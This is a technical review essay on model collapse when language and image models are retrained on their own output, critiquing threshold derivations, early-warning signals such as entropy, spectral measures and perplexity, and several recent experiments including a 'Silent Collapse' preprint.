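Tipping-point theory applies to the simplest model of a system trained on its own output, but real systems rarely meet the conditions for a useful warning. Truong and Truong are more pessimistic. In the March 2026 revision of *Entropy Collapse* (2025), they derive an exact threshold for recursive training and argue that collapse there is abrupt and therefore comes without warning. The threshold is correct for their equation, but the lack of warning doesn't follow from it, and their own formula for the gain contradicts that conclusion.

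### A loop that sharpens its own output

The model is a list of *N* words, each with a probability *p*. Every generation raises the probabilities to a power α, rescales them so that they add up to 1, and mixes in a share β of fresh data in which all words are equally common:

new *p* = (1 − β) · *p*^α / Σ *p*^α + β/*N*.

If α is above 1, the first step favours common words, while the fresh data move all words back towards equal shares. With two words, α = 1.43 and no fresh data, a 60:40 split becomes 64:36 after one generation, 70:30 after two and 92:8 after five.

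The exponent corresponds to temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's word choices are. At temperature *T*, the model picks each word with a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). If the next model learns the resulting frequencies perfectly, then α = 1/*T*, and any temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. Without fresh data, the effect compounds. After nine generations at *T* = 0.9, the word probabilities match those of the original model at a temperature of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

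Marchi, Soatto and colleagues had already used this mapping in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024), for a loop in which data accumulate. They proved that, without enough external data, a temperature below 1 drives the model towards a few outputs, and a temperature above 1 makes the remaining outputs equally likely. They liken a temperature of 1 to a marginally stable system, which an arbitrarily small error can destabilise.

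To find the threshold, start with every word at 1/*N* and give one of them a small extra share *d*, taken from the others. Then

(1/*N* + *d*)^α ≈ *N*^(−α) · (1 + α*Nd*).

The gains and losses cancel in the sum, so after rescaling the extra share is α*d*, and after mixing in the fresh data it is (1 − β)α*d*. The gain is therefore (1 − β)α, and the state of equal shares is stable as long as

α < 1 / (1 − β).

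At temperature *T*, the share of fresh data must exceed 1 − *T*, which is 10% at *T* = 0.9 and 30% at *T* = 0.7.

Truong and Truong's main example has a vocabulary of 50 words and β = 0.003, which puts the threshold at α = 1.003. The equal state becomes unstable at that threshold, and the system moves to a state in which one word has 82% of the probability. Entropy falls by 70%, from 3.91 to 1.18 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

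### The test on a small transformer

Truong and Truong also trained a two-layer transformer repeatedly on its own output, with a vocabulary of 50 words and sequences of 16 tokens. They tried 92 combinations of α and β, with eight random seeds for each. At all four levels of fresh data, from 0.3% to 10%, the network kept its diversity at low α and lost it at high α, as predicted. But the boundary was about 15% higher than the formula predicts. The predicted thresholds range only from 1.003 to 1.111, so the error is larger than the whole predicted effect of β in the experiment.

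They attribute the offset to the system's small size and propose a correction factor of 1 + *c*/*N*, with *c* ≈ 7.5. But they fitted *c* to the offset at a single vocabulary size, so the correction is bound to match it. The derivation above holds for any *N*, and when they simulated the equation directly with 50 words, the threshold came out at 1.005. The 15% offset must come from something the equation leaves out, such as sampling noise or imperfect learning.

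The theory also predicts that the time to collapse is inversely proportional to the distance above the threshold. A fit to four points from the transformer gave an exponent of 1.14 ± 0.13, compared with the predicted 1. Truong and Truong excluded a point closer to the threshold because results varied too much between seeds, and excluded points further away, where collapse took 2.7 and 4.0 times as long as predicted. Their claim that the result is universal is also weaker than it sounds, because the three "update mechanisms" behind it are the same equation with α multiplied by 0.5, 1 and 2.

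Independent evidence on temperature comes from larger models and real text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, retrained GPT-2 and SmolLM2 (117 and 360 million parameters) on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages for nine generations. A diversity score that penalises repeated phrases fell by about 70% in both models at *T* = 0.9 but didn't fall in either at *T* = 1. α = 1/*T* predicts this contrast, although two temperatures can't locate a threshold. Human-written prompts stayed in the loop, and each generation started again from the original pretrained model, so the loop had anchors that the equation lacks.

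GPT-2 also failed at *T* = 1, but differently. Its perplexity on human text rose from 29 to 59, a larger rise than at *T* = 0.9, and its output became more varied but incoherent. An entropy alarm designed to detect concentration would therefore have missed this failure.

### Does an abrupt collapse rule out a warning?

Truong and Truong state that variance and autocorrelation stay finite up to the threshold. Strictly speaking, their equation has neither, because it contains no noise. Adding small random disturbances near the equal state turns it into the recovery equation of the previous section, with *a* = (1 − β)α. That product reaches 1 exactly at the threshold, so slowing down should appear. For β = 0.003, the formulas give:

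| α | Gain | Variance factor, 1/(1 − gain²) | Generations for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.897 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.987 | 39 | 53 |
| 1.00 | 0.997 | 167 | 231 |

Their result for the time to collapse supports the same conclusion. Small deviations hardly grow just above the threshold, so collapse takes ever longer as the system approaches it from above. The same slowing means that deviations hardly shrink just below the threshold.

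One could defend the narrower claim that entropy in particular gives no useful warning. Entropy is at its maximum when all words are equally likely, so a small deviation lowers it only in proportion to the deviation's square. Suppose each generation learns from a million sampled words. Between α = 0.90 and α = 1.00, the average shortfall in entropy grows about 33-fold, but only from 0.0001 to 0.004 nats, which is still 0.1% of the maximum. Over the same range, the typical fluctuation in a single word's share grows from 1.6% to 9% of its normal value. Tracking individual words would therefore be more promising than tracking total entropy.

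Recovery slows down before a fold even though a fold is abrupt, so the general argument from abruptness fails. Truong and Truong reserve slowing down for continuous transitions and wrongly give the fold as an example of one. They classify systems by the curvature of the feedback, which determines how far a system falls after losing stability, but whether it slows down beforehand depends on the gain near the healthy state. To support their claim that abrupt transitions lack such signs, they cite a 2008 paper by Guttal and Jayaprakash, whose title describes changing skewness as "an early warning signal of regime shifts in ecosystems".

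Their threshold turns into a fold if the fresh data are slightly uneven. Suppose one word makes up 3% of the fresh data instead of 2%, and the other 49 share the rest equally. Solving the equation again for β = 0.003 shows that the healthy state now merges with an unstable state and disappears at α ≈ 1.0014 instead of 1.0030. Human text is far more uneven than this, so a fold is probably more realistic.

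### Tipping before the threshold

Much of the pessimism is still justified for other reasons, one of which is that a loop can collapse while its healthy state is still stable. Truong and Truong describe the equal state as the only attractor below the threshold, which conflicts with the two coexisting states they report elsewhere. For 50 words and β = 0.003, the equation has a stable state dominated by one word once α reaches about 1.0013, while the equal state remains stable until α = 1.0030. Between these values, a large enough random fluctuation can tip the system from the equal state into the dominated one. For that to happen, one word's share would have to rise from 2% to about 12% at α = 1.0015, to 5% at 1.0020, and to only 3% at 1.0025.

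This range is tiny, but it widens with more fresh data and a lower temperature. At *T* = 0.9, the equal state is stable once fresh data exceed 10%, but the state dominated by one word disappears only at about 21%. At *T* = 0.7, these thresholds are 30% and 55%. A loop between the two thresholds may recover from every small disturbance and still collapse after one bad batch of data. This is called noise-induced tipping, and *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that slowing down may be weak or absent before it.

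Collapse is also reversible in Truong and Truong's equation, although they say that late interventions fail once a system has collapsed. At *T* = 0.7, a developer can restore diversity by raising the share of fresh data above 55%. Going back to 31% would not be enough, even though that share would have protected the healthy state from small disturbances.

The transformer experiment showed two stable states starting 3% below the threshold. If this refers to the theoretical threshold, the equation can't explain the result at β = 0.003. In that case α = 1 is only 0.3% below the threshold, and at α = 1 or less, retraining doesn't sharpen the distribution, so any amount of fresh data eventually restores equal shares.

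Sampling noise could be part of the explanation, and it is also a problem for any warning signal. If each generation learns from only 1,000 words, sampling alone makes the share of a word that should have 2% vary by about 0.44 percentage points. From this, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 5.7 points at α = 1.00, nearly three times the word's share. The formula no longer holds for fluctuations that large, and the loop doesn't stay anywhere near equal shares. Keeping the fluctuation to a tenth of the word's share would take about 800,000 words per generation. Whether the noise is weak enough, one of the four conditions Du Plessis and colleagues list for the classical signals, therefore depends heavily on how much text each generation uses.

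### Loops that start past the threshold

For critical slowing down to give a warning, the system must also pass through a period in which it is still stable but becoming less so. Many loops have no such period. With *T* = 0.7 and 5% fresh data, for example, the gain is 0.95/0.7 = 1.36 from the first generation, so the loop is unstable from the start and a small deviation grows tenfold in about seven and a half generations. The developer chose the temperature and the data mix before the loop began, so neither moved slowly towards a threshold. A later change in either setting would usually be a jump between two generations rather than the slow, steady pressure that the theory assumes.

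Truong and Truong apply this reasoning to the experiment of Shumailov and colleagues. They say it used temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9 and label smoothing of 0.05 to 0.10, a training technique that gives every word a little extra probability and so acts like uniform fresh data. From these settings they calculate gains of 1.06 to 1.36 and conclude that the theory predicts collapse throughout. But a temperature of 0.9 with smoothing of 0.10 gives a gain of 1.00. In addition, the *Nature* article by Shumailov and colleagues describes five-way beam search and mentions neither a temperature nor label smoothing. The match with that experiment therefore does not confirm the theory.

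Loops without fresh data at *T* = 1 are a special case because their gain is always exactly 1 and they lose diversity through sampling alone, like the word list resampled from itself. Jangjoo shows that for exponential families, expected entropy then falls steadily from the start, and faster in models with more parameters. Such a loop collapses without crossing a threshold, and its autocorrelation doesn't rise beforehand because the gain doesn't change.

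In both kinds of loop, one can still look for the damage itself while it is small. A deviation that grows by 36% per generation is visible for some time before it ruins the output, if someone measures the right quantity. The lead time depends on how fast the deviation grows and how small a deviation one can detect, not on critical slowing down.

### Ten generations are too few

Even a loop that approaches its threshold slowly will usually be too short for the classical method. Most retraining experiments run for about ten generations. The standard error of an estimated lag-1 autocorrelation *a* is roughly √((1 − *a*²)/*n*) for *n* measurements, so ten measurements give a standard error of about 0.14 even at *a* = 0.9.

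Short series also bias the estimate downwards, because one has to estimate the average from the same few points. The usual approximation for this bias is −(1 + 3*a*)/*n*. With ten measurements, a true value of 0.5 will on average appear as 0.25, and a true value of 0.9 as 0.53. A system close to its threshold would then look about as stable as one that halves every deviation each generation. The exact correction depends on the estimator. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (2019), which covers single-patient clinical trials, gives a smaller bias, about −0.2 for *a* = 0.9 and ten measurements, but still describes the bias as substantial in small samples. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) draws on work going back to Kendall and to Marriott and Pope.

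Correcting the bias doesn't remove the random error. To distinguish a gain of 0.90 from one of 0.99, the standard error should be about 0.03, which takes about 200 generations at a constant gain. Each independent estimate from a rolling window would need that many generations. Extra measurements within a generation don't help either, because the output feeds back only when the next model learns from it.

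### What the equation leaves out

The entropy-collapse model treats every word as an independent item. A language model chooses words in context, and may become repetitive in some contexts while staying varied in others. The equation also assumes uniform fresh data, settings that never change, a model that learns the frequencies of its training text perfectly, and an unlimited sample in each generation. The unlimited sample rules out sampling error, which is a serious omission because Shumailov and colleagues identify it as the primary cause of model collapse.

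The equation also assumes that new data replaces the old in every generation. Marchi and colleagues study a loop in which data accumulates. Each new output is a shrinking fraction of the pool, so the model changes more and more slowly. When shares are nearly equal and no external data is added, their equation implies that a deviation grows as the size of the pool to the power α − 1. At *T* = 0.7, the pool would have to grow about 215-fold for the deviation to grow tenfold. With replacement and no fresh data, the same growth takes six or seven generations. Accumulation doesn't stabilise the loop in this case, but it could delay collapse well beyond the life of any actual model series.

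### Measuring the gain directly

Slowing down is only an indirect sign that the gain is close to 1, so it may be better to measure the gain itself by adding a known disturbance to the training data. For example, a developer could train two copies of the next model on datasets that are identical except that one word's share is 0.2 percentage points higher in the second, and then compare how often the two copies use that word. If the difference is 0.27 points, the gain is 0.27/0.2, or 1.35, and if it is 0.18 points, the gain is 0.9.

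If each copy produces a million words and the chosen word normally makes up 2% of the output, sampling noise would give this estimate a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to recognise a loop far past its threshold, but not to distinguish 0.99 from 1.01. Planting disturbances in many words would improve the precision, if their gains are similar. The test needs two training runs instead of 200 generations, and it also works on loops that never had a stable phase. However, it measures only the response to the disturbance the developer chose, and a loop may damp extra uses of a word but amplify a factual error or a habit of flattery.

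Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a measure of this kind for a different loop, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. His reproduction number is

*R* = χ*a* / σ.

Here *a* is the recursive gain, or how much a small improvement in AI research capability raises the productivity of later research if none of the benefit is lost. (It is not the autocorrelation *a* used above.) The factor χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder as capability rises. With *a* = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, *R* is 0.75, and the effect of an improvement fades over successive development cycles. If only χ changed, rising to 0.8, *R* would be 1.2 and the effect would compound.

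The threshold at a reproduction number (*R*) of 1 resembles the one in recursive retraining. Just above it, amplification is so slow that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Fast progress does not prove that *R* exceeds 1 either, because more researchers or more computing power can speed up development without changing *R* in the basic model. A group can also cross the threshold when none of its members would alone. If two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.6 and each passes on gains worth 0.5 to the other, the pair has a combined value of 1.1. Developers whose models train on one another's output would face a similar problem, since a test inside one company would miss the part of the loop that runs through the others.

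Estimating *R* would require several measurements that nobody has yet combined. Burtsev calls for evidence on the causal effect of AI capability on research productivity, the fraction of gains that reach successor systems, the length of the development cycle and the rising difficulty of progress. A controlled comparison of research teams using older and newer models could help estimate the effect on productivity, and records of which AI-generated improvements end up in the next system could help estimate the fraction of gains passed on. Estimating σ would require comparing the resources needed for successive improvements while holding AI's contribution constant. Burtsev says that no direct empirical estimates constrain the recursive gain or the rate of hardening in his scenarios, so his projected dates illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

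The deviation that the reproduction number tracks is an increase in research capability, measured as a fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. Loss of rare words, narrower output and false beliefs affect the number only if they change that cost. A laboratory could therefore have an *R* of 0.7 while the loss of diversity in its models has a gain of 1.36 per generation, or an *R* of 1.2 while careful use of fresh data keeps their output stable.

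## What changes first when a language model is retrained on its own text?

Even a training loop that was unstable from the start can show warning signs if someone measures the damage while it is small. In several experiments, the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts narrowed while its perplexity on human text was still improving. This narrowing has limited use as a warning because it also happens in models that don't collapse.

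### Why perplexity reacts late

A model can get much worse at predicting rare words with little change in its perplexity. Perplexity is e^*L*, where *L* is the average of −ln *p* over a test text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Every word has the same weight, so rare words have little effect on the average. If they make up 0.5% of the text and the model halves the probability it gives to each of them, *L* rises by 0.005 × ln 2 = 0.0035, and a perplexity of 20 becomes 20.07. Even if the model cuts those probabilities to a hundredth, perplexity only reaches 20.5. The probability lost by rare words also goes to common ones, which the model then predicts slightly better. This is consistent with *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, which lists worse performance on rare entities among the early signs of collapse.

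Perplexity is also slow to register overconfidence. Take a context in which human writers use one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. This is how the two measures respond as a model that starts with the right probabilities becomes more and more certain of the first word:

| Model's probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 0.61 | 1.84 |
| 80:20 | 0.50 | 1.89 |
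| 95:5 | 0.20 | 2.55 |
| 99:1 | 0.06 | 4.01 |

In the first step, entropy falls by 18% while perplexity rises by 3%. Perplexity is at its minimum when the model matches the text, so a small error raises it in proportion to the square of the error, whereas entropy falls in direct proportion to the error. Entropy was insensitive in the previous section's model because all words had nearly equal shares, which is rare in real text. Later, perplexity changes more than entropy because it has no upper limit and rises steeply when the model is confidently wrong.

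Entropy alone is a weak warning sign because it can fall when a model is improving as well as when it is narrowing. In the example, if human writers used the first word 95% of the time, a model that moved from 70:30 to 95:5 would be learning to match them, and its entropy would fall by the same amount.

Not every loop has a quiet phase before test performance worsens. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on its own high-temperature text. The model's perplexity on human-written test text rose at every step from the first model to the fifth.

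### Four candidate signals

*Entropy on fixed prompts* is the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, in nats, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. Because the prompts stay the same, any change in the entropy comes from the model. Halving this entropy is a drastic change. A fall from 3.48 to 1.74 nats, for example, is like going from 32 equally likely next words to about 6.

*Representation drift* measures how much a model's internal state changes from one generation to the next. Let **z** be the activations in the network's next-to-last layer, averaged over the fixed prompts. The drift in generation *g* is

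*S* = ‖**z**(*g*) − **z**(*g* − 1)‖² / ‖**z**(*g* − 1)‖²,

usually averaged over several generations. Under this definition a *fall* in drift is the warning, because a collapsing model supposedly has less and less room to vary. But a model that is settling into a good state also changes less and less. And because **z** is an average, shifts in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out.

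*Rare-word share* needs a list of words that are rare in the original text. It can be measured as the fraction of generated words that are on the list, or as the fraction of the list that appears in the output. The two measures can diverge when some rare words disappear and the remaining ones become more common. An image experiment in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* shows that a total can be misleading. After the image model had gone through six rounds of retraining on pictures of clothing and accessories, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Random disturbances added to the synthetic data had pushed other items across the classifier's boundary into the bag category and scattered the typical bags away from its centre.

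Rare-word measures also need a lot of text. A word with frequency *p* has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3/*p* generated words, which is 300,000 words for a frequency of one in 100,000. In a smaller sample, a word may be missing just by chance.

The *spectral measure* tracks how many different directions a model's answers take in meaning. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, have the model answer a fixed set of prompts and convert each answer into a vector **v** of *m* = 384 numbers, using a separate encoder that never changes. They add up the matrices **vv**ᵀ of all *n* answers to get the Gram matrix *G*, and compute

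*U* = ln det(*G* + δ*I*) − *m* ln *n*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and δ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much the answers vary along each of 384 perpendicular directions. With two directions, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give a logarithm of 0, while 1.9 and 0.1 give −1.66, although their total is the same. The measure is therefore most sensitive to the directions that are disappearing. It needs only the model's output, so an outsider could apply it to a deployed system. Its precision depends on the number of answers analysed, and halving the error takes four times as many.

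### The spectral measure over 50 generations

Gu and colleagues' recursive experiment used the same small model as the 2024 *Nature* study, OPT-125m, with 1,000 short passages of software documentation as prompts and no original text in the training data. In one loop, each generation started again from the original model and learned from the latest synthetic text. In the other, each generation continued from its predecessor's weights. The change in *U* since the start was as follows:

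| Generation | Restarted from the original model | Continued from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 4 | −109 | −103 |
| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 7 | −145 | −277 |
| 8 | −159 | −483 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

Dividing these numbers by 384 and taking the exponential shows how the geometric mean of the eigenvalues changed. By generation 50, it had fallen by about a third in the restarted loop and by 98% in the continued one, but the two loops were almost indistinguishable through generation 6. An alarm set at −200, just below the restarted loop's lowest value of −181, would have gone off in generation 7 of the continued loop and never in the restarted one. However, that threshold is easy to choose with hindsight, and each loop ran only once. The continued loop's values also swung widely, which would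 make it hard to tell a recovery from a pause in the decline.

We can't tell from the experiment how early such an alarm would be, because Gu and colleagues left out perplexity by design and set no threshold for failure. Repetition increased in both loops, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 73% to 33% in the restarted loop and from 72% to 25% in the continued one, so the restarted loop isn't a healthy control. They argue that the spectral measure dropped before phrases became heavily concentrated in the continued loop. But they compared curves rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the apparent timing depends on how extreme each measure eventually became. In the restarted loop, *U* had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of distinct word pairs, which is much easier to compute.

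They also calculate a second, more cautious measure, which assumes that any unanalysed answers could be as varied as possible. They treat a sharp fall in *U* without a fall in this second measure as a sign of early collapse, but their figures give little support to that idea. In the restarted loop, the changes in the two measures differed by 8.9 in nearly every generation. Their formulas give such a constant gap when no answers are left unanalysed, because the two measures then differ only by a term for sample size, so their agreement is not confirmation.

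In the continued loop, the cautious measure jumped to +1,921 in generation 19. Gu and colleagues attribute this to answers concentrating in a few dominant directions. But if all the vectors have the same length, concentration can only lower this measure. A change in the number of usable answers seems a likelier cause, since it would alter the contribution assumed for the unanalysed answers.

### Wrong answers in fluent text

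For most users, the loss of facts matters more than the loss of variety. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, retrained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, for about 15 generations on text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. They tested it on 500 questions from five subjects of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy fell early with 100% synthetic text, around the middle of the run with 50%, and later with 25%. With 25% and 50%, the model kept giving well-formed, confident answers, but more of them were wrong. With 100%, it eventually produced gibberish.

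One history question was about what motivated the Spanish in the Americas. In generation 4 of the 25% loop, the model gave the correct answer, expanding the territories under Spanish control, with a probability of 0.945. It chose "escaping oppression at home" instead in generation 6, with a probability of 0.936, and again in generation 12, with a probability of 0.957. The model's confidence was similarly high in all three generations, so monitoring confidence alone would have missed the error.

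However, ordinary perplexity did reveal the damage when Keisha and colleagues measured it on human text. In the fully synthetic loop, perplexity on human text climbed steeply between generations 5 and 10, while perplexity on the model's own output stayed roughly stable. Testing the model on text like its own therefore gave false reassurance. The researchers don't report when accuracy and perplexity each began to deteriorate, so the experiment doesn't establish which deteriorates first.

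In a single comparison of two retraining loops, the loop whose output lost more entropy also lost more accuracy. When the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, the entropy of the output fell from 4.2 to 2.5, and accuracy on questions about world religions fell by about 0.8 percentage points per generation. When the text had been selected for its relevance to religion, entropy fell only from 3.5 to 3.3, and accuracy fell by 0.05 points per generation.

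Another measure, an automatic score for whether an answer agrees logically with the correct one, rose late in the fully synthetic loop even though the answers were getting worse. It rose because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

The type of prompt also affects when accuracy breaks down. With 50% synthetic text, accuracy on US history broke down at generation 6 when the prompt contained worked examples, at generation 7 with a plain question, and at generation 8 with a request for a short answer. A lead time measured with one type of prompt therefore doesn't carry over to another.

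There is reason for some caution about these numbers. The average accuracies reported for these three formats are 0.41, 0.58 and 0.72, but the chart of the same experiment ends at 0.35. In the Spanish example, generation 0 should be the same unmodified model in every loop, yet its listed answer is wrong in the fully synthetic loop and right in the other two. With 100 questions per subject, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a small drop in one subject between two generations could be due to chance.

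### Collapse with high diversity

Signals of narrowing can also miss a failure, because a model can fail without narrowing. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, retrained eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own text for at least three generations. Three of them, one Granite and two Qwen models, became incoherent although at least 98% of the four-word sequences in their output were still distinct. The failure was visible in perplexity and in a growing distance from the original text. Perplexity measured how badly a separate model, GPT-2-large, predicted the generated text, and for Granite it peaked at about 670 in generation 2. The distance is measured from the starting point, not from the previous generation as representation drift is, so the warning sign is a rise rather than a fall.

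These were the results when every request to the model had its own random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Much faster losses of diversity came from the way the software used seeds. If a whole batch shares one seed in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, every text receives the same random draws at the same positions, so the draws favor the same words in unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the favored words more likely, and if the next generation reuses the seed, they appear even more often.

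In StableLM-2-1.6B, the fraction of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when all requests shared one seed and every generation reused it. The fraction ended at 0.95 when the shared seed changed every generation, and at 0.999 when each request had its own seed. Measuring the speed of a collapse or the lead time of a warning therefore requires knowing how the text was sampled. Liu and Han found signs of the same copying in data released from a peer-reviewed collapse experiment with a much larger model, Gemma-2-27B.

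A sign of this collapse appeared before any training. In the first batch from five of the models, 6% to 9% of the texts generated with a shared seed began with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% with separate seeds. But this overlap would have failed as an alarm, because a loop that starts with the same shared seed and then changes it produces the same first batch and keeps its diversity.

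### Five runs on children's stories

*Silent Collapse*, a preprint by Zhang (May 2026), is the most direct attempt to measure a lead time. Its central claim is that a recursive system deteriorates internally and becomes harder to repair while its loss, perplexity and accuracy remain stable or even improve.

The main experiment consists of five independent runs on TinyStories. Zhang dated the hidden phase from the first generation in which entropy on fixed prompts fell below half its starting value. When entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang used whichever of the entropy and drift criteria was met first. Overt failure was the first generation in which perplexity rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed above that level. The alarm came at a median of generation 4 and overt failure at a median of generation 6, with a median lead time of two generations. Zhang states that the alarm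 came first in all five runs.

The published quartiles contradict that statement. The lower and upper quartiles were generations 4 and 6 for the alarms, and both were generation 6 for the failures. The upper quartile of five values is usually the fourth smallest, so at least two alarms came in generation 6 or later, while at most one run failed after generation 6. In at least one run, therefore, the alarm came no earlier than the failure. The other common way of calculating quartiles leads to the same conclusion. Perhaps Zhang counted ties as successes, but an alarm in the same generation as the failure leaves no time to act.

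Five detections in five runs are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, and they give no false-alarm rate because all five runs failed. Using drift when entropy was ambiguous also gives the alarm a second way to go off, which would raise the number of false alarms in healthy runs.

It is unclear whether the loss of rare words is a reliable early sign, even though in theory they should disappear first. The revised version of the paper names only entropy and drift as robust early signs, and says that the tail, where the rare words are, erodes early "in some settings". Its theoretical section still describes tail coverage as revealing contraction before standard metrics change. It also lists erosion of the tail among the marks of late, visible collapse. The paper therefore doesn't establish that rare words give an earlier warning than entropy, or a dependable warning at all.

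### The same alarm on GPT-2

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on WikiText-2 and published the values for every generation. One run used only the model's own text, one mixed in 10% real data, and one used a monitor that adjusted the mixture. The starting entropy was 3.48, so the alarm level was 1.74.

| Generation | Entropy, self-fed | Perplexity, self-fed | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real | Entropy, monitored | Perplexity, monitored |
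|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 | 2.80 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 | 2.63 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 | 2.51 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 | 2.56 | 20.9 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 | 2.56 | 20.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 | 2.55 | 20.2 |
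| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 | 2.46 | 21.0 |

In the self-fed run, the alarm goes off in generation 4 and perplexity passes 115, five times its minimum, in generation 7, so the lead time by the TinyStories criteria is three generations. But perplexity had started to rise in generation 3, before the alarm, and by generation 4 it had reached 50.1, more than twice its minimum. If overt failure were defined as a doubling of perplexity, the lead time would be zero. Much of the lead time therefore comes from setting the alarm at a halving of one measure and overt failure at a fivefold rise in the other.

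In the run with 10% real data, entropy dropped to 1.69 in generation 2 and set off the alarm. Entropy then recovered to 2.21 by generation 10, and perplexity never rose more than 22% above its minimum, so the alarm was false by the same criteria.

Zhang defines the hidden phase as the period when entropy is below half its starting value while perplexity is still near its own. The self-fed run never met both conditions at once. In generation 3, its entropy was still 61% of the starting value, and by generation 4, its perplexity was 62% above its starting value. Only the run with 10% real data met the definition, in generations 2 and 3, and it recovered.

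If the alarm level were lowered to 40% of the starting entropy, the alarm would still go off in generation 4 of the self-fed run but not in the other two runs. No entropy level could have warned of the collapse in generation 3 without also setting off the alarm in the run with real data, where entropy fell below 2.12. A plain perplexity alarm, set at twice the lowest value so far, would have given the same results as the 40% entropy alarm. These levels were all chosen after the results were known, so they show only that entropy had no demonstrated advantage here.

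Over the first two generations of the self-fed run, the distribution narrowed, with entropy falling by 24%, while perplexity, the standard measure, improved by 26%. But the monitored run changed almost as much, with entropy down by 20% and perplexity by 24%, and it stayed healthy. The two runs diverged clearly only in generation 3, in both entropy and perplexity. The early fall in entropy may largely reflect adaptation to the subject and format of the text.

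Zhang is right that a single perplexity reading can be ambiguous. The self-fed model's perplexity was nearly the same in generation 1 (25.7) and generation 3 (25.2), but its entropy fell from 3.07 to 2.12. Someone who saw only the latest perplexity could not tell these states apart, but earlier readings would show that perplexity was falling in generation 1 and rising in generation 3.

### Images, and a change of labels

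In the third experiment, an image classifier was trained for 25 generations on labels it had assigned itself, using 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Zhang calls this a stress test because the procedure made the labels more certain than the classifier's own predictions. Accuracy peaked and then declined. Entropy fell before the decline, and in many runs the classifier lost rare predictions and reliable confidence levels later.

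This extends the pattern to a different kind of model, but it is weak evidence for a warning signal. Training on sharpened labels pushes a classifier towards more confident predictions by design, so entropy should fall whether or not accuracy is about to. A useful control would apply the same sharpening to mostly correct labels. If entropy fell just as far without a later loss of accuracy, the signal would only be detecting the sharpening.

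### Can early action repair the model?

A warning is worth more if early repair is easier than late repair. To test this, Zhang took one of the TinyStories runs and tried to restore the models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8. There were three levels of treatment, which differed in the share of real data and the number of training steps. A normal generation has 1,600 steps. Perplexity after treatment was:

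| Generation | 0.5% real, 400 steps | 2% real, 800 steps | 10% real, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

Under the weakest treatment, the models from generations 6 and 8 recovered much less well than the earlier ones. Zhang concludes that recoverability weakens before the failure becomes visible, but the table doesn't support that timing. The first clear deterioration is in generation 6, which is also the median generation of overt failure. The model from generation 4 recovered better than the one from generation 2 under all three treatments, and under the strongest treatment the earliest model ended with the highest perplexity.

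The results suggest that late repair needs more real data or more training, but they come from a single run, and the design can't separate the two because both increased together. Later models may also simply have started from a higher perplexity, in which case perplexity itself would predict how hard the repair will be. To show that a hidden state matters, researchers would have to give the same treatment to models with the same perplexity but different entropies, and repeat this over several runs.

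### Did the monitor help?

Zhang's monitor turns the signals into a controller. It tracks entropy and related measures on the fixed prompts, combines them into a slowly changing trust score, and reduces the share of synthetic data when trust falls. On TinyStories, Zhang compared it with several alternatives, including one that used the trust scores in random order and so removed any benefit from their timing:

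| Method | Average synthetic share | Final perplexity | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 89% | about 190 million | 0.32 |
| Monitor | 27% | 11.91 ± 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Trust scores in random order | 29% | 11.56 ± 1.13 | 2.06 |
| Fixed share of 50% | 50% | 13.72 ± 0.09 | 2.14 |
| Fixed share of 27% | 27% | 10.94 ± 0.21 | 2.11 |

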